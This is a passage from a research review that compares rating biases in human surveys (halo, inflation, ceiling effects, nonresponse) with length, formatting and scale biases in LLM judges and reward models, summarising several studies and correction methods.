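On both sets, the person with more halo had at least as much as any judge. This does not establish that judges have less halo than people, because the people's scores were unchanged, but including the judges in the calculation raised their residual correlations from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59.

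A likely reason is that the statistical model estimates each essay's quality from all of that essay's scores. When all the scores come from people, the estimate follows their overall impressions, so little of those impressions remains in the residuals. With 11 judges and two people, the estimate mostly follows the judges. If a person then disagrees with the judges about an essay, the difference appears in that person's residuals for every trait and looks like halo.

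Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and calls for a pre-registered comparison on the same essays and traits. The author acknowledges that they ran the extra check only after seeing the original result and might not have run it if the original hypothesis had clearly failed.

There is better evidence for a remedy, which is to score each trait in a separate call. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges do this for five traits in 125 Brazilian essays, so each prompt contained none of the other scores. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This comparison avoids the main problem with comparing judges and people, because the judges, essays and traits stayed the same.

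The improvement suggests that about half of the measured halo came from producing the scores together. The rest may reflect an overall impression that affects every call, or real connections between the traits. The test was exploratory and not pre-registered. Scoring the traits separately also requires five calls per essay instead of one.

People cannot forget an essay between questions in the same way, but having them rate every item on one trait before starting the next trait is a partial substitute. Kern and colleagues used two such layouts in their experiment with tweets, although they did not measure halo effects.

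### Famous names in the prompt

A well-known name can also influence a model's judgement, much as a product description influences a user's. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a language model to choose, as an investor, between the same two business descriptions. They added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed the business. Kazemi, one of the researchers, was the unknown name. Each famous name shifted the model's choices by about 13 percentage points compared with Kazemi's.

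Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, but for their standard question they asked which business was more likely to succeed. A famous investor's support might improve a company's chances, so some response to the name could be reasonable. Asking which description was better written would be a stricter test. Their paper is also a preliminary draft, and the result comes from 20 runs per name on a single pair of descriptions.

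*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) found halo effects in all 20 models it tested, which are now old. The models' average score was 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.02 for random choices. The tests used invented management decisions, so they do not show how strongly a halo would affect a judge that compares AI responses.

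Developers can reduce the influence of reputation by removing the names of people, companies and models from the judge's prompt when those names have no bearing on quality. A confident tone is harder to remove because it is part of the response, and rewriting the response in a neutral tone could change what it claims.

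## Length and formatting bias

Length bias means favouring a longer response more than its content deserves, and formatting bias means doing the same for a response with headings, lists or bold type. Researchers have documented both extensively in preference models. Survey research has no direct equivalent of either, because respondents rarely compare a text of 100 words with one of 300. A patient rates one hospital stay, and a poll respondent chooses between options of a few words each. Survey researchers who study length usually study the length of the questionnaire.

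### Effort and thoroughness

Labellers may prefer longer responses because of the effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by apparent effort. A patient, for example, may rate a doctor highly because the consultation lasted half an hour, whatever happened in it. The heuristic is reasonable for judging people, since careful work often takes longer. But a language model can add 200 words in seconds, and labellers usually know that a machine wrote both responses. The heuristic could therefore explain their preference for length only if they kept applying it where it no longer makes sense.

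People also judge what they can't easily check by what they can see, as when a diner judges a kitchen's hygiene by the state of the tablecloths. This habit is related to the halo effect and satisficing. If labellers treat length as a sign of thoroughness in this way, they should favour it most when the content is hard to check, and stop favouring it when they can see that the extra words are padding.

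Either habit might explain human raters' choices, but it would explain a reward model's length bias only if the model learned it from those choices.

### Early reward models

AI developers noticed early on that RLHF made responses longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) investigated how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from longer responses. The researchers trained small Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of long answers to general questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with conversations whose preference labels were generated automatically.

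"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" grouped responses by length and checked whether rewards also rose within each group. On WebGPT, training increased the average response from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at a given length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

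Reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

WebGPT's target is 156 tokens, so any response of that length scores 1 and any response of 78 tokens scores 0.5. The last two columns of the table below show how often language models imitating human raters preferred the trained model to the version before RLHF.

| Dataset | Longer response preferred in the labels | Correlation of reward with length | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
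|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. A length bias in the simulated raters may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each WebGPT question from the original model and kept the longest, those responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving too far from the original model pushed training towards more descriptive responses rather than repetition.

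The labels favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason in the training process. On most pairs, the reward models never learned to score one response much higher than the other. When they did, the longer response had usually won. Their most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter response had won, so they seemed to have learned little beyond the easy rule of favouring longer responses.

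Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, the correlation with length nearly disappeared, and the resulting language model wrote shorter responses that beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

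### Pairs rewritten to isolate a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether people like length itself or the information that often comes with it, using the same kind of rewritten pairs as in their flattery test. They also studied structure (such as lists), jargon, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs for each feature.

Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote became the human verdict. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, because most of those questions concerned research on language processing. Since the researchers knew what the study was testing, their verdicts are weaker evidence of what ordinary readers prefer.

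Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three model judges, using two measures:

Skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

Miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions

The ideal skew is the human skew, whether or not that is 50%. A model can match it and still be miscalibrated. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, people prefer the longer version only in the first five and a model prefers it only in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but the miscalibration is 100%.

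The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%, so the reward models and the human majority disagreed on at least 26% of pairs. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, but both chose the structured version about 90% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

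Part of that 39.4% probably comes from noise in the human verdicts. Suppose that for every pair, 60% of readers prefer the shorter version. A majority of three randomly chosen readers would prefer it only about 65% of the time, so even a model that always sided with most readers would disagree with the recorded verdict on about 35% of pairs.

The judges' verdicts on length may be about as noisy as coin tosses. Their agreement averaged 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, while three people tossing coins would average 75%. Noise is a less convincing explanation for why the reward models disagreed with the judges on vagueness. The judges' agreement there was 85.7%, and the reward models still disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs.

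In the human results, people seem to prefer longer answers more for their thoroughness than for the apparent effort behind them. WebGPT's labellers chose the longer answer slightly more often than not, perhaps because it tended to say more. Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowd workers usually chose the shorter version when the extra length was meant to add nothing. If they had been rewarding apparent effort, they should have favoured the longer one. However, the two groups judged different questions and responses, so this comparison is only suggestive.

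The rewriting was also imperfect. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the response longer "but change *nothing* else", which is hard to do. In their example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains examples, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a lot of technical vocabulary. Crowd workers may have rejected such versions for their clumsy wording rather than their length. The paper's appendix also has the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, so readers can't check how GPT-4o made the plain versions.

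### Opposite signs and the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much more of a feature one response in each pair had, and correlated that difference with which response won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose a response with more length, jargon and so on, while the reward model was more likely to choose it.

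The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. That is true of the size of the correlations but overlooks their signs, which are negative for people and positive for the reward model. If the reward model had simply exaggerated these people's preferences, its correlation would be more negative than theirs. The averages also combine structure, which people strongly favoured, with padding and jargon, which they mostly rejected.

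The reward models may have learned from labels that reflected different preferences. All four were trained on the Skywork dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its response pairs. The label favoured the structured response in 65.5% of pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues call these labels human, but Skywork combines several datasets, and some of its labels probably did not come from people. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the creators of one of these datasets, OffsetBias, built its pairs from response errors. The 65.5% therefore describes the reward models' training data, but not necessarily the choices of human raters.

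To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add a feature, such as extra length, to the rejected response in preference pairs, then trained the reward models further on those pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The improvement was clearest for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models' skew fell from 60.1% to about 45%, much closer to the human figure, but their miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. They favored long responses less, but did not clearly get better at predicting which ones people would like. For structure, where the reward models had initially matched people, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, which could also be chance.

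### Markdown and padding

Soumik (2026) tested five judges on formatting and length separately, in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Thakur and colleagues' study of trivia answers. Each formatting pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of these pairs.

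To test for length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs in which a model had expanded a short answer without being asked to add facts, and 25 in which a program had cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. The length preference in the table is the share of expanded pairs in which the judge chose the longer version, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Length preference, expanded pairs | Chose the full answer, cut pairs |
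|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −0.04 | 96% |
| Two people | 57% | – | – |

Four of the five judges chose markdown far more often than the two people did. But two people reading 30 pairs is a very small sample for a human standard, particularly when one of them wrote the paper. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, and agreed on only 53% of pairs. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points for their average of 57%, which would put Llama's figure just outside the range and Gemini 2.5 Pro's far outside it. Even with that margin, the result is weak evidence of how other readers would choose. Soumik excluded a third person's answers because that person chose the first response in all 30 pairs.

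The crowd workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose structured responses about 90% of the time, much more often than Soumik's two readers chose markdown. This may be because GPT-4o improved the answers' organisation as well as their layout, or because the questions suited lists better. Among Soumik's judges, the preference for formatting varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics but had no overall preference for it in creative writing. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in readability for technical answers, in which case not every preference for markdown is a bias.

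The two readers saw rendered headings and bullet points, while a language model normally receives markdown as text with symbols such as asterisks. A list that is easier for a person to scan does not have the same advantage for a model, so a model judge's preference for it must have another cause, such as the judge's training.

On the expanded pairs, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers, while Claude and GPT-4o did not. All five usually recognised the full answer in the cut pairs, so even the judges that favoured padding responded to missing content. In 16 of the 50 expanded pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored the judges by which text was actually longer.

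Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict helped with formatting but not with length. On a scale from −1 to 1, it reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but GPT-4o's length preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

### Correct verdicts that a cue overturns

Zhou and colleagues tested whether longer or better-formatted text could make a judge change a correct verdict. They started with pairs of responses that people had judged, and had a model rewrite both so that the worse one gained a misleading feature and the better one lost it. Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite.

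The rates for length ranged from 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 73.8% for Auto-J, an older model trained specifically to judge, across 18 judges and reward models. The rates for attractive formatting ranged from 12.2% for Kimi K2 to 61.9% for Auto-J. One of the Skywork reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied had rates of 22.2% for length and 46.8% for formatting, while its successor had 15.5% and 20.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger and better preference data, although Skywork's developers may have changed other things too.

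The bias sensitivity rate counts only changes from right to wrong, so it can make an unstable judge look biased, as can the flip rate in the swap test. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118. Much of Claude's apparent sensitivity may therefore be instability, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts moved mostly towards the misleading feature.

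The benchmark may also leave out some of the most misleading pairs. To check that the better response was still better after rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice matched the original human verdict, which removed 209 of the 500 length pairs. In some of these, the rewriting had probably changed which response was better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured both padding and markdown in Soumik's tests, so in others it may have chosen the worse response because of the added length.

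### Length-controlled win rates

Developers who can't change a judge can adjust its results afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with a fixed set of reference responses, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

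The adjustment is a regression that splits the judge's preference into separate parts:

P(model's response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + w × L + d))

Here m is the model's general advantage over the reference, and d adjusts for differences in instruction difficulty. L is the difference in length on a scale from −1 to 1, and w is the weight of that difference in the judge's preference. The scale flattens at both ends, so an extra 100 words count for less when one response is already much longer. Once the regression has estimated these values, the researchers set L to zero and recalculate the win rate as if both responses had the same length.

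Suppose all instructions are equally hard, so that d is zero. A model wins 60% of comparisons when its response is one standard deviation longer than the reference (L = 0.76), and 31% when it is one standard deviation shorter (L = −0.76). The corresponding values of m + w × L are 0.41 and −0.81. At equal length L is zero, so the model's advantage is m, the midpoint of these values. This is −0.20, which gives a win rate of 45%. If the model nearly always writes the longer response, its raw win rate will be close to 60% and it will appear to beat the reference, even though its length-controlled win rate is only 45%.

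With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. On the leaderboard, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while a model based on Mistral, whose responses were more than twice as long on average, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Adjusting AlpacaEval for response length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though a gain of this size could still be chance (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had given length more weight than Chatbot Arena's voters did. But those voters may also favour longer responses, so the match doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is free of length bias.

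### Style-controlled rankings

The same method works for formatting. Dubois and colleagues point out that a regression can include other features, such as the presence of lists. Style-controlled rankings, which Chatbot Arena introduced in 2024, apply this idea to human votes by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures a difference in style between the two responses, such as a difference in length or number of headings, and each w is the weight that voters give it. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, an advantage of 0.41 in log-odds. A's responses are usually longer and contain more lists, and the regression attributes 0.15 of the advantage to length and 0.10 to lists. The remaining 0.16 gives A a style-controlled win rate of 54%.

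If longer responses win more often with a model judge than with people, reducing the effect of length brings the judge's verdicts closer to people's. But when people themselves prefer well-formatted responses, removing the effect of formatting from their votes makes the ranking a worse record of what they like. The ranking may still be a better record of which model gives more accurate answers, if formatting and accuracy are unrelated.

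### When useful detail takes space

Longer responses are sometimes better. A recipe needs quantities, and a list of a medicine's interactions has to be complete. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate because longer responses can be more informative. A regression that uses only response length cannot distinguish useful detail from padding.

Suppose a coding assistant writes short answers to easy requests and long ones to hard requests, where it adds the checks that keep a program from crashing. It wins on the hard requests because its code works. Since the assistant wins more often when its responses are longer, the regression attributes some of those wins to length. The length-controlled win rate is then calculated as if the assistant could shorten its answers without making them worse, when in reality it would have to leave out the checks. The difficulty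 term only partly prevents this, because it describes the instruction and not the content of a particular response.

Dubois and colleagues found the same weakness by trying to game their own method. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate was appropriately low, at 3.7%. The basic adjustment raised it to 25.9%, because it attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at full length. Limiting the weight of length in the regression reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

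The adjustment is most reliable when length varies for reasons unrelated to content, as when a developer instructs a model to be more verbose. Even then, some of the difference in win rates may reflect a real difference in quality. After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's concise responses still won only 41.9% of comparisons with its ordinary ones, perhaps because they left out some useful information.

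Developers can check for this with pairs like Soumik's. A good correction should remove a judge's preference for padding but keep its preference for complete answers over cut ones. Developers can also fit the regression separately for each kind of task, since a list may help someone follow instructions but spoil a short story. If a model's raw and length-controlled win rates are still far apart, people can read a sample of its long winning responses and mark whether the additional text helps answer the question.

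## Ceiling effects and inflated ratings

A ceiling effect occurs when a scale has no room at the top, so ratings crowd at the maximum and real differences disappear. A guest who gave last year's rented flat five stars out of five can't rate this year's higher, even if she liked it more. Inflation occurs when a norm against giving less than the maximum makes ratings overstate how satisfied people are. A disappointed guest may still give five stars because he thinks four would insult the host or lead to fewer bookings. Both guests leave the same rating as someone whose stay was excellent.

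Suppose raters score two AI systems on a scale that stops at 5. Half of each system's answers are worth 4, and the other half are worth 6 for system A and 8 for system B. The raters judge every answer correctly but cannot enter more than 5, so both systems average 4.5, although their true averages are 5 and 6. Collecting more ratings would not reveal the difference. Improving A's better answers from 6 to 8 would not change its recorded average, but a smaller improvement in its weaker answers, from 4 to 5, would raise that average to the maximum.

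### Top-box scores in hospitals

Many satisfaction surveys have a ceiling effect. In *Psychometric properties of the Press Ganey® Outpatient Medical Practice Survey*, patients gave individual items the highest mark 55.4% to 84.1% of the time, and 29.3% of patients had the maximum total score, which was calculated from 24 items. *The Rasch Analysis Shows Poor Construct Validity and Low Reliability*, which examines a questionnaire about assistive devices, argues that so many patients are unlikely to be equally satisfied. A patient who starts at the maximum also can't report later improvement.

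The American hospital survey reports "top-box" scores, the percentage of patients who choose the most positive answer. For nurses' communication, that answer is "always". For the overall rating from 0 to 10, HCAHPS's *Summary Analyses* counts a 7 or 8 as a middle answer, so only a 9 or 10 is in the top box. Most patients give high ratings, but hospitals still differ widely. Across 3,949 hospitals, the median top-box score for the overall rating was 72%, while the best 5% of hospitals scored at least 87% and the worst 5% scored 57% or less (HCAHPS, 2026).

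Top-box scoring measures only the share of respondents who choose the highest ratings. If 72% of patients at each of two hospitals answer 9 or 10, the hospitals get the same score, even if the remaining patients answer 8 at one and 2 at the other. HCAHPS also publishes the percentage of patients who give the least positive answers, which would distinguish these two hospitals.

The median top-box score was 80% for nurses' communication but only 59% for quietness. Patients evidently do not choose the top answer for everything, so some of the praise for nurses probably reflects good care. But patients may also find it easier to criticise a noisy building than a person.

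### Airbnb ratings

In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers compared average ratings on Airbnb with those on TripAdvisor. Both sites use a five-star scale and round each property's average to the nearest half-star. The table shows the figures for 2015.

| Type of property | Mean rating | Share rated 4.5 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb properties | 4.7 | 94% |
| TripAdvisor vacation rentals | 4.6 | 84% |
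| TripAdvisor bed and breakfasts | 4.2 | 56% |
| TripAdvisor hotels | 3.8 | 26% |

Much of the gap between Airbnb and hotels could come from the type of accommodation, since TripAdvisor's vacation rentals also score highly. Zervas and colleagues therefore compared the ratings of about 2,000 properties listed on both sites. The gap shrank to 0.1 stars on average, but 14% more of these properties had at least 4.5 stars on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor.

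This comparison holds the property constant but not the guests, who may have different tastes. In four American cities in 2015, the rank correlations between the two sites' ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.33. They would be higher if TripAdvisor's reviewers shared Airbnb guests' tastes and were merely stricter. The correlations may be low partly because ratings that are nearly all 4.5 or 5 leave little variation to compare.

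In *Our commitment to providing the highest quality stays*, Airbnb reports that more than four in five reviews in one year gave five stars, and credits its efforts to improve listings and deter hosts from cancelling. Better stays would raise ratings, but so would more lenient guests, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which was responsible.

### Separating inflation from improvement

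To separate them, researchers need a second measure of satisfaction that people have less reason to inflate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) uses two such measures from an online labour market for remote work such as programming. Between 2007 and 2016, the share of jobs with a perfect public rating rose from 33% to 85%.

One measure was a private question about whether employers would hire the worker again. The platform promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they probably or definitely would not, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

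The other measure was the text of employers' reviews. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later ones. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars in 2006 to 4.86 in 2016, but the 2016 reviews would have averaged only 4.25 by the early standard. They estimate that inflation accounts for the remaining 0.61 stars, about 68% of the increase. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

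The exact share is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards. Written praise can become inflated too, and if it did, both estimates are too low.

Evidence about the cause came in March 2015, when the platform began to show each worker's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings so that workers could not tell who had given which score. Employers who feared only retaliation therefore would have had no reason to change their scores. But private scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to harm workers' prospects, although some workers may also have started asking for high scores.

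In their model, an employer gives bad work a good rating when

c × Δw ≥ b

Here Δw is the pay a worker loses from a bad rating, c is the share of that loss the employer feels, and b is the value the employer places on honesty. If a bad rating costs the worker $100 and the employer feels a tenth of that, the employer will be honest only if they value honesty at more than $10.

Filippas and colleagues argue that inflation then reinforces itself. Once most workers have five stars, four stars makes a worker look poor, so giving four stars does more harm and fewer employers do it. The basic model, which has only two possible ratings, does not capture this, because in it the penalty for a bad rating shrinks as dishonest ratings spread and a good rating comes to mean less.

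### Crowded scores in AI data

People who rate anonymous AI responses have less reason to be kind, since a low rating won't hurt a host or worker. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) covers 45,796 ratings by American workers of AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. On the nine-point scale, 1 meant the response needed complete rework, 7 meant it was just good enough to use without edits, and 9 meant it was of superior quality. In the 4,501 ratings set aside for testing, workers gave 61.1% of responses a 7 or higher.

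The workers rejected nearly four in ten responses, so their ratings were much less concentrated near the top than Airbnb's. The practical descriptions on the scale may have helped, or more of the responses may have been poor.

Lyu and Thompson also tested 33 combinations of judge model, prompt and training. On the same responses, the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly everything the same score. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of responses because its scores clustered near the threshold of 7. A judge can therefore nearly match people's average score and still be far off on how much work is acceptable.

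In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10, while GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale for the same solutions. The scale did not cause this crowding, since the Qwen3 judges could have given lower scores. The crowding may be related to the leniency that leads other judges to accept invalid feedback.

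Other AI judges cluster their scores in other parts of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written explanations were coherent legal analyses. The three language models in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) used 0 and 5 too rarely on a clinical scale from 0 to 5. Judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit also compressed the scale, scoring the weakest essays higher than humans did and the strongest essays lower.

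A judge that gives almost every solution a 10 cannot identify the best one. A judge that scores essays only 3.5 or 7.5 can separate passes from fails, but it cannot rank the essays within either group.

### What paired comparison gains and loses

Paired comparison avoids the ceiling because the rater does not score either response. Suppose raters compare random answers from systems A and B in the earlier example. B wins whenever its answer is worth 8, which is half the time. It loses when its 4 meets A's 6, a quarter of the time, and ties when both answers are worth 4. Counting each tie as half a win, B wins 62.5% of comparisons, a difference that the capped scale hid.

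Comparisons can also help judges that use scales poorly. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a study in which a small Llama model scored texts by English learners. Switching from individual scores to paired comparisons raised the model's agreement with human grades from 0.021 to 0.633, on a measure where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

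Pairwise comparisons lose information about absolute quality. Since only the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores counts, two travel plans that both miss the last train can split the votes 60–40, just as two excellent plans can. A leaderboard based on such votes ranks the systems but does not show whether any of them is good enough to use. If every system improves by the same amount, their win rates against one another stay the same.

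Choosing a judge by its rankings causes a similar problem. When Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose the judge that best reproduced workers' preferences between responses, its acceptance rate on other tasks was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the judge with the most accurate acceptance rate reduced that error to 5.8 points, with a small loss in ranking accuracy.

An AI judge can give numerical scores that poorly reflect absolute quality. Lyu and Thompson changed one fine-tuned model's prompt so that it scored about five responses together instead of one at a time, and added scored examples. The correlation between its scores and individual worker ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but the correlation between its average score for each task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The model seemed to be ranking the responses within each set, which made it worse at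 identifying which tasks AI did well. The task-level correlation did not fall consistently for other models.

Developers can recover some information about absolute quality by comparing every system with the same fixed set of reference responses, as AlpacaEval does. The results show whether systems are improving relative to the reference, but someone still has to decide whether the reference is acceptable.

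### Near-ties between strong systems

Small biases determine more verdicts when systems are close in quality. Suppose two systems, C and D, answer 100 questions. C's answer is better on 48, D's is better on 32, and the two are equally good on 20. Raters choose the better answer when there is one, but when the answers are equally good, they choose D's 60% of the time because it is longer. D therefore gets 12 of the equal pairs and C gets 8, so C wins 56 to 44.

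Now suppose both systems improve until their answers are equally good on 80 questions, with C better on 12 and D better on 8. If the raters are as biased as before, they choose D in 48 of the equal pairs and C in 32. D then wins by 56 to 44, so the bias now decides the result.

A tie option would solve the problem if raters used it for all 80 equal pairs, since C would then lead by 12 to 8. But some raters may think the longer answer is better, and others may declare a tie to avoid reading closely. A single tie button also doesn't record how good the two answers are, though separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" would partly record this.

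Scores are useless for comparing responses when too many of them are tied. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, Llama 3.3 70B gave the two responses different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs in which workers had rated one higher.

### Finer scales and clearer anchors

Extending the scale to 8 would fix the original example because the raters already know what each answer is worth, but real raters benefit less. *Designing questionnaires* compared two scales for hospital inpatients and found a smaller ceiling effect on a longer numeric scale than on a shorter one with a label for each answer, but ratings still clustered near the top. The scales also ran in opposite directions, so length may not explain the whole difference. A longer scale also does little to reduce inflation if people learn to treat any rating below 10 as an insult.

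Finer scales do not reliably help model judges either. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, across six benchmarks, judges agreed with people most on a 0-to-5 scale and least on a 0-to-10 scale. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best range varied with the judge and the dataset.

Developers can often get finer scores on the same scale by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability a judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another response a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. Taking the most likely score gives both a 4, while averaging gives 4.4 and 4.1. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of scoring usually worked better than taking a single score. Averaging can't help when a judge puts nearly all the probability on the same number for every response.

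Labels can set a higher standard for the top rating. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites a randomised trial on an online labour market in which labels such as "the best I have ever hired" significantly reduced inflated ratings. An employer can give a good worker a lower rating than that without insulting them.

Scored examples are meant to show model judges what each number means. In Lyu and Thompson's tests of a model without fine-tuning, adding examples raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and workers' ratings by only 0.02 to 0.03. Scoring several responses together raised it by 0.08 to 0.09, although that prompt also asked for fewer kinds of rating.

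Lyu and Thompson had more success correcting acceptance rates afterwards. They used worker ratings to estimate the probability that a response with a given judge score was acceptable, which brought the judges' overall acceptance rates to within 0.1 percentage points of the workers'. But a constant estimate that ignored the judge did about as well. Even after a separate correction to the scores, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual worker ratings.

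## Missing ratings and ratings with no opinion behind them

A satisfaction average describes only the people who gave a rating. If they differ from the people who didn't, the average has nonresponse bias, even if every rating is honest. The opposite problem occurs when people without an opinion give a rating, perhaps because the form won't let them continue otherwise.

### Patients who do not reply

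In recent years, about a quarter of the patients sampled for the American hospital survey have answered it. Suppose 72% of a hospital's respondents rate it 9 or 10. With a response rate of 25%, the patients who gave those ratings make up 18% of the sample. The share of the whole sample who would rate it 9 or 10 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to 93%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but they can't be ruled out from the ratings alone.

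Mazor, Clauser and colleagues (2002), in *A Demonstration of the Impact of Response Bias on the Results of Patient Satisfaction Surveys*, found that primary care doctors whose patients responded at higher rates also had higher average ratings. This would be expected if dissatisfied patients reply less often, although the doctors' patients may have differed in other ways. When the researchers simulated surveys in which dissatisfied patients replied less often, measured satisfaction was too high, especially for the doctors with the lowest scores.

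A short formula gives the size of the error. Let y be a person's satisfaction and p the probability that they respond. In a large group, the respondents' average is close to the mean of p × y divided by the mean of p. Subtracting the true average satisfaction leaves:

Error in the respondents' average = covariance of p and y / mean of p

The covariance is the mean of p × y minus the product of the means of p and y. It is positive when satisfied people respond more often, negative when dissatisfied people do, and zero when response has no linear relationship with satisfaction.

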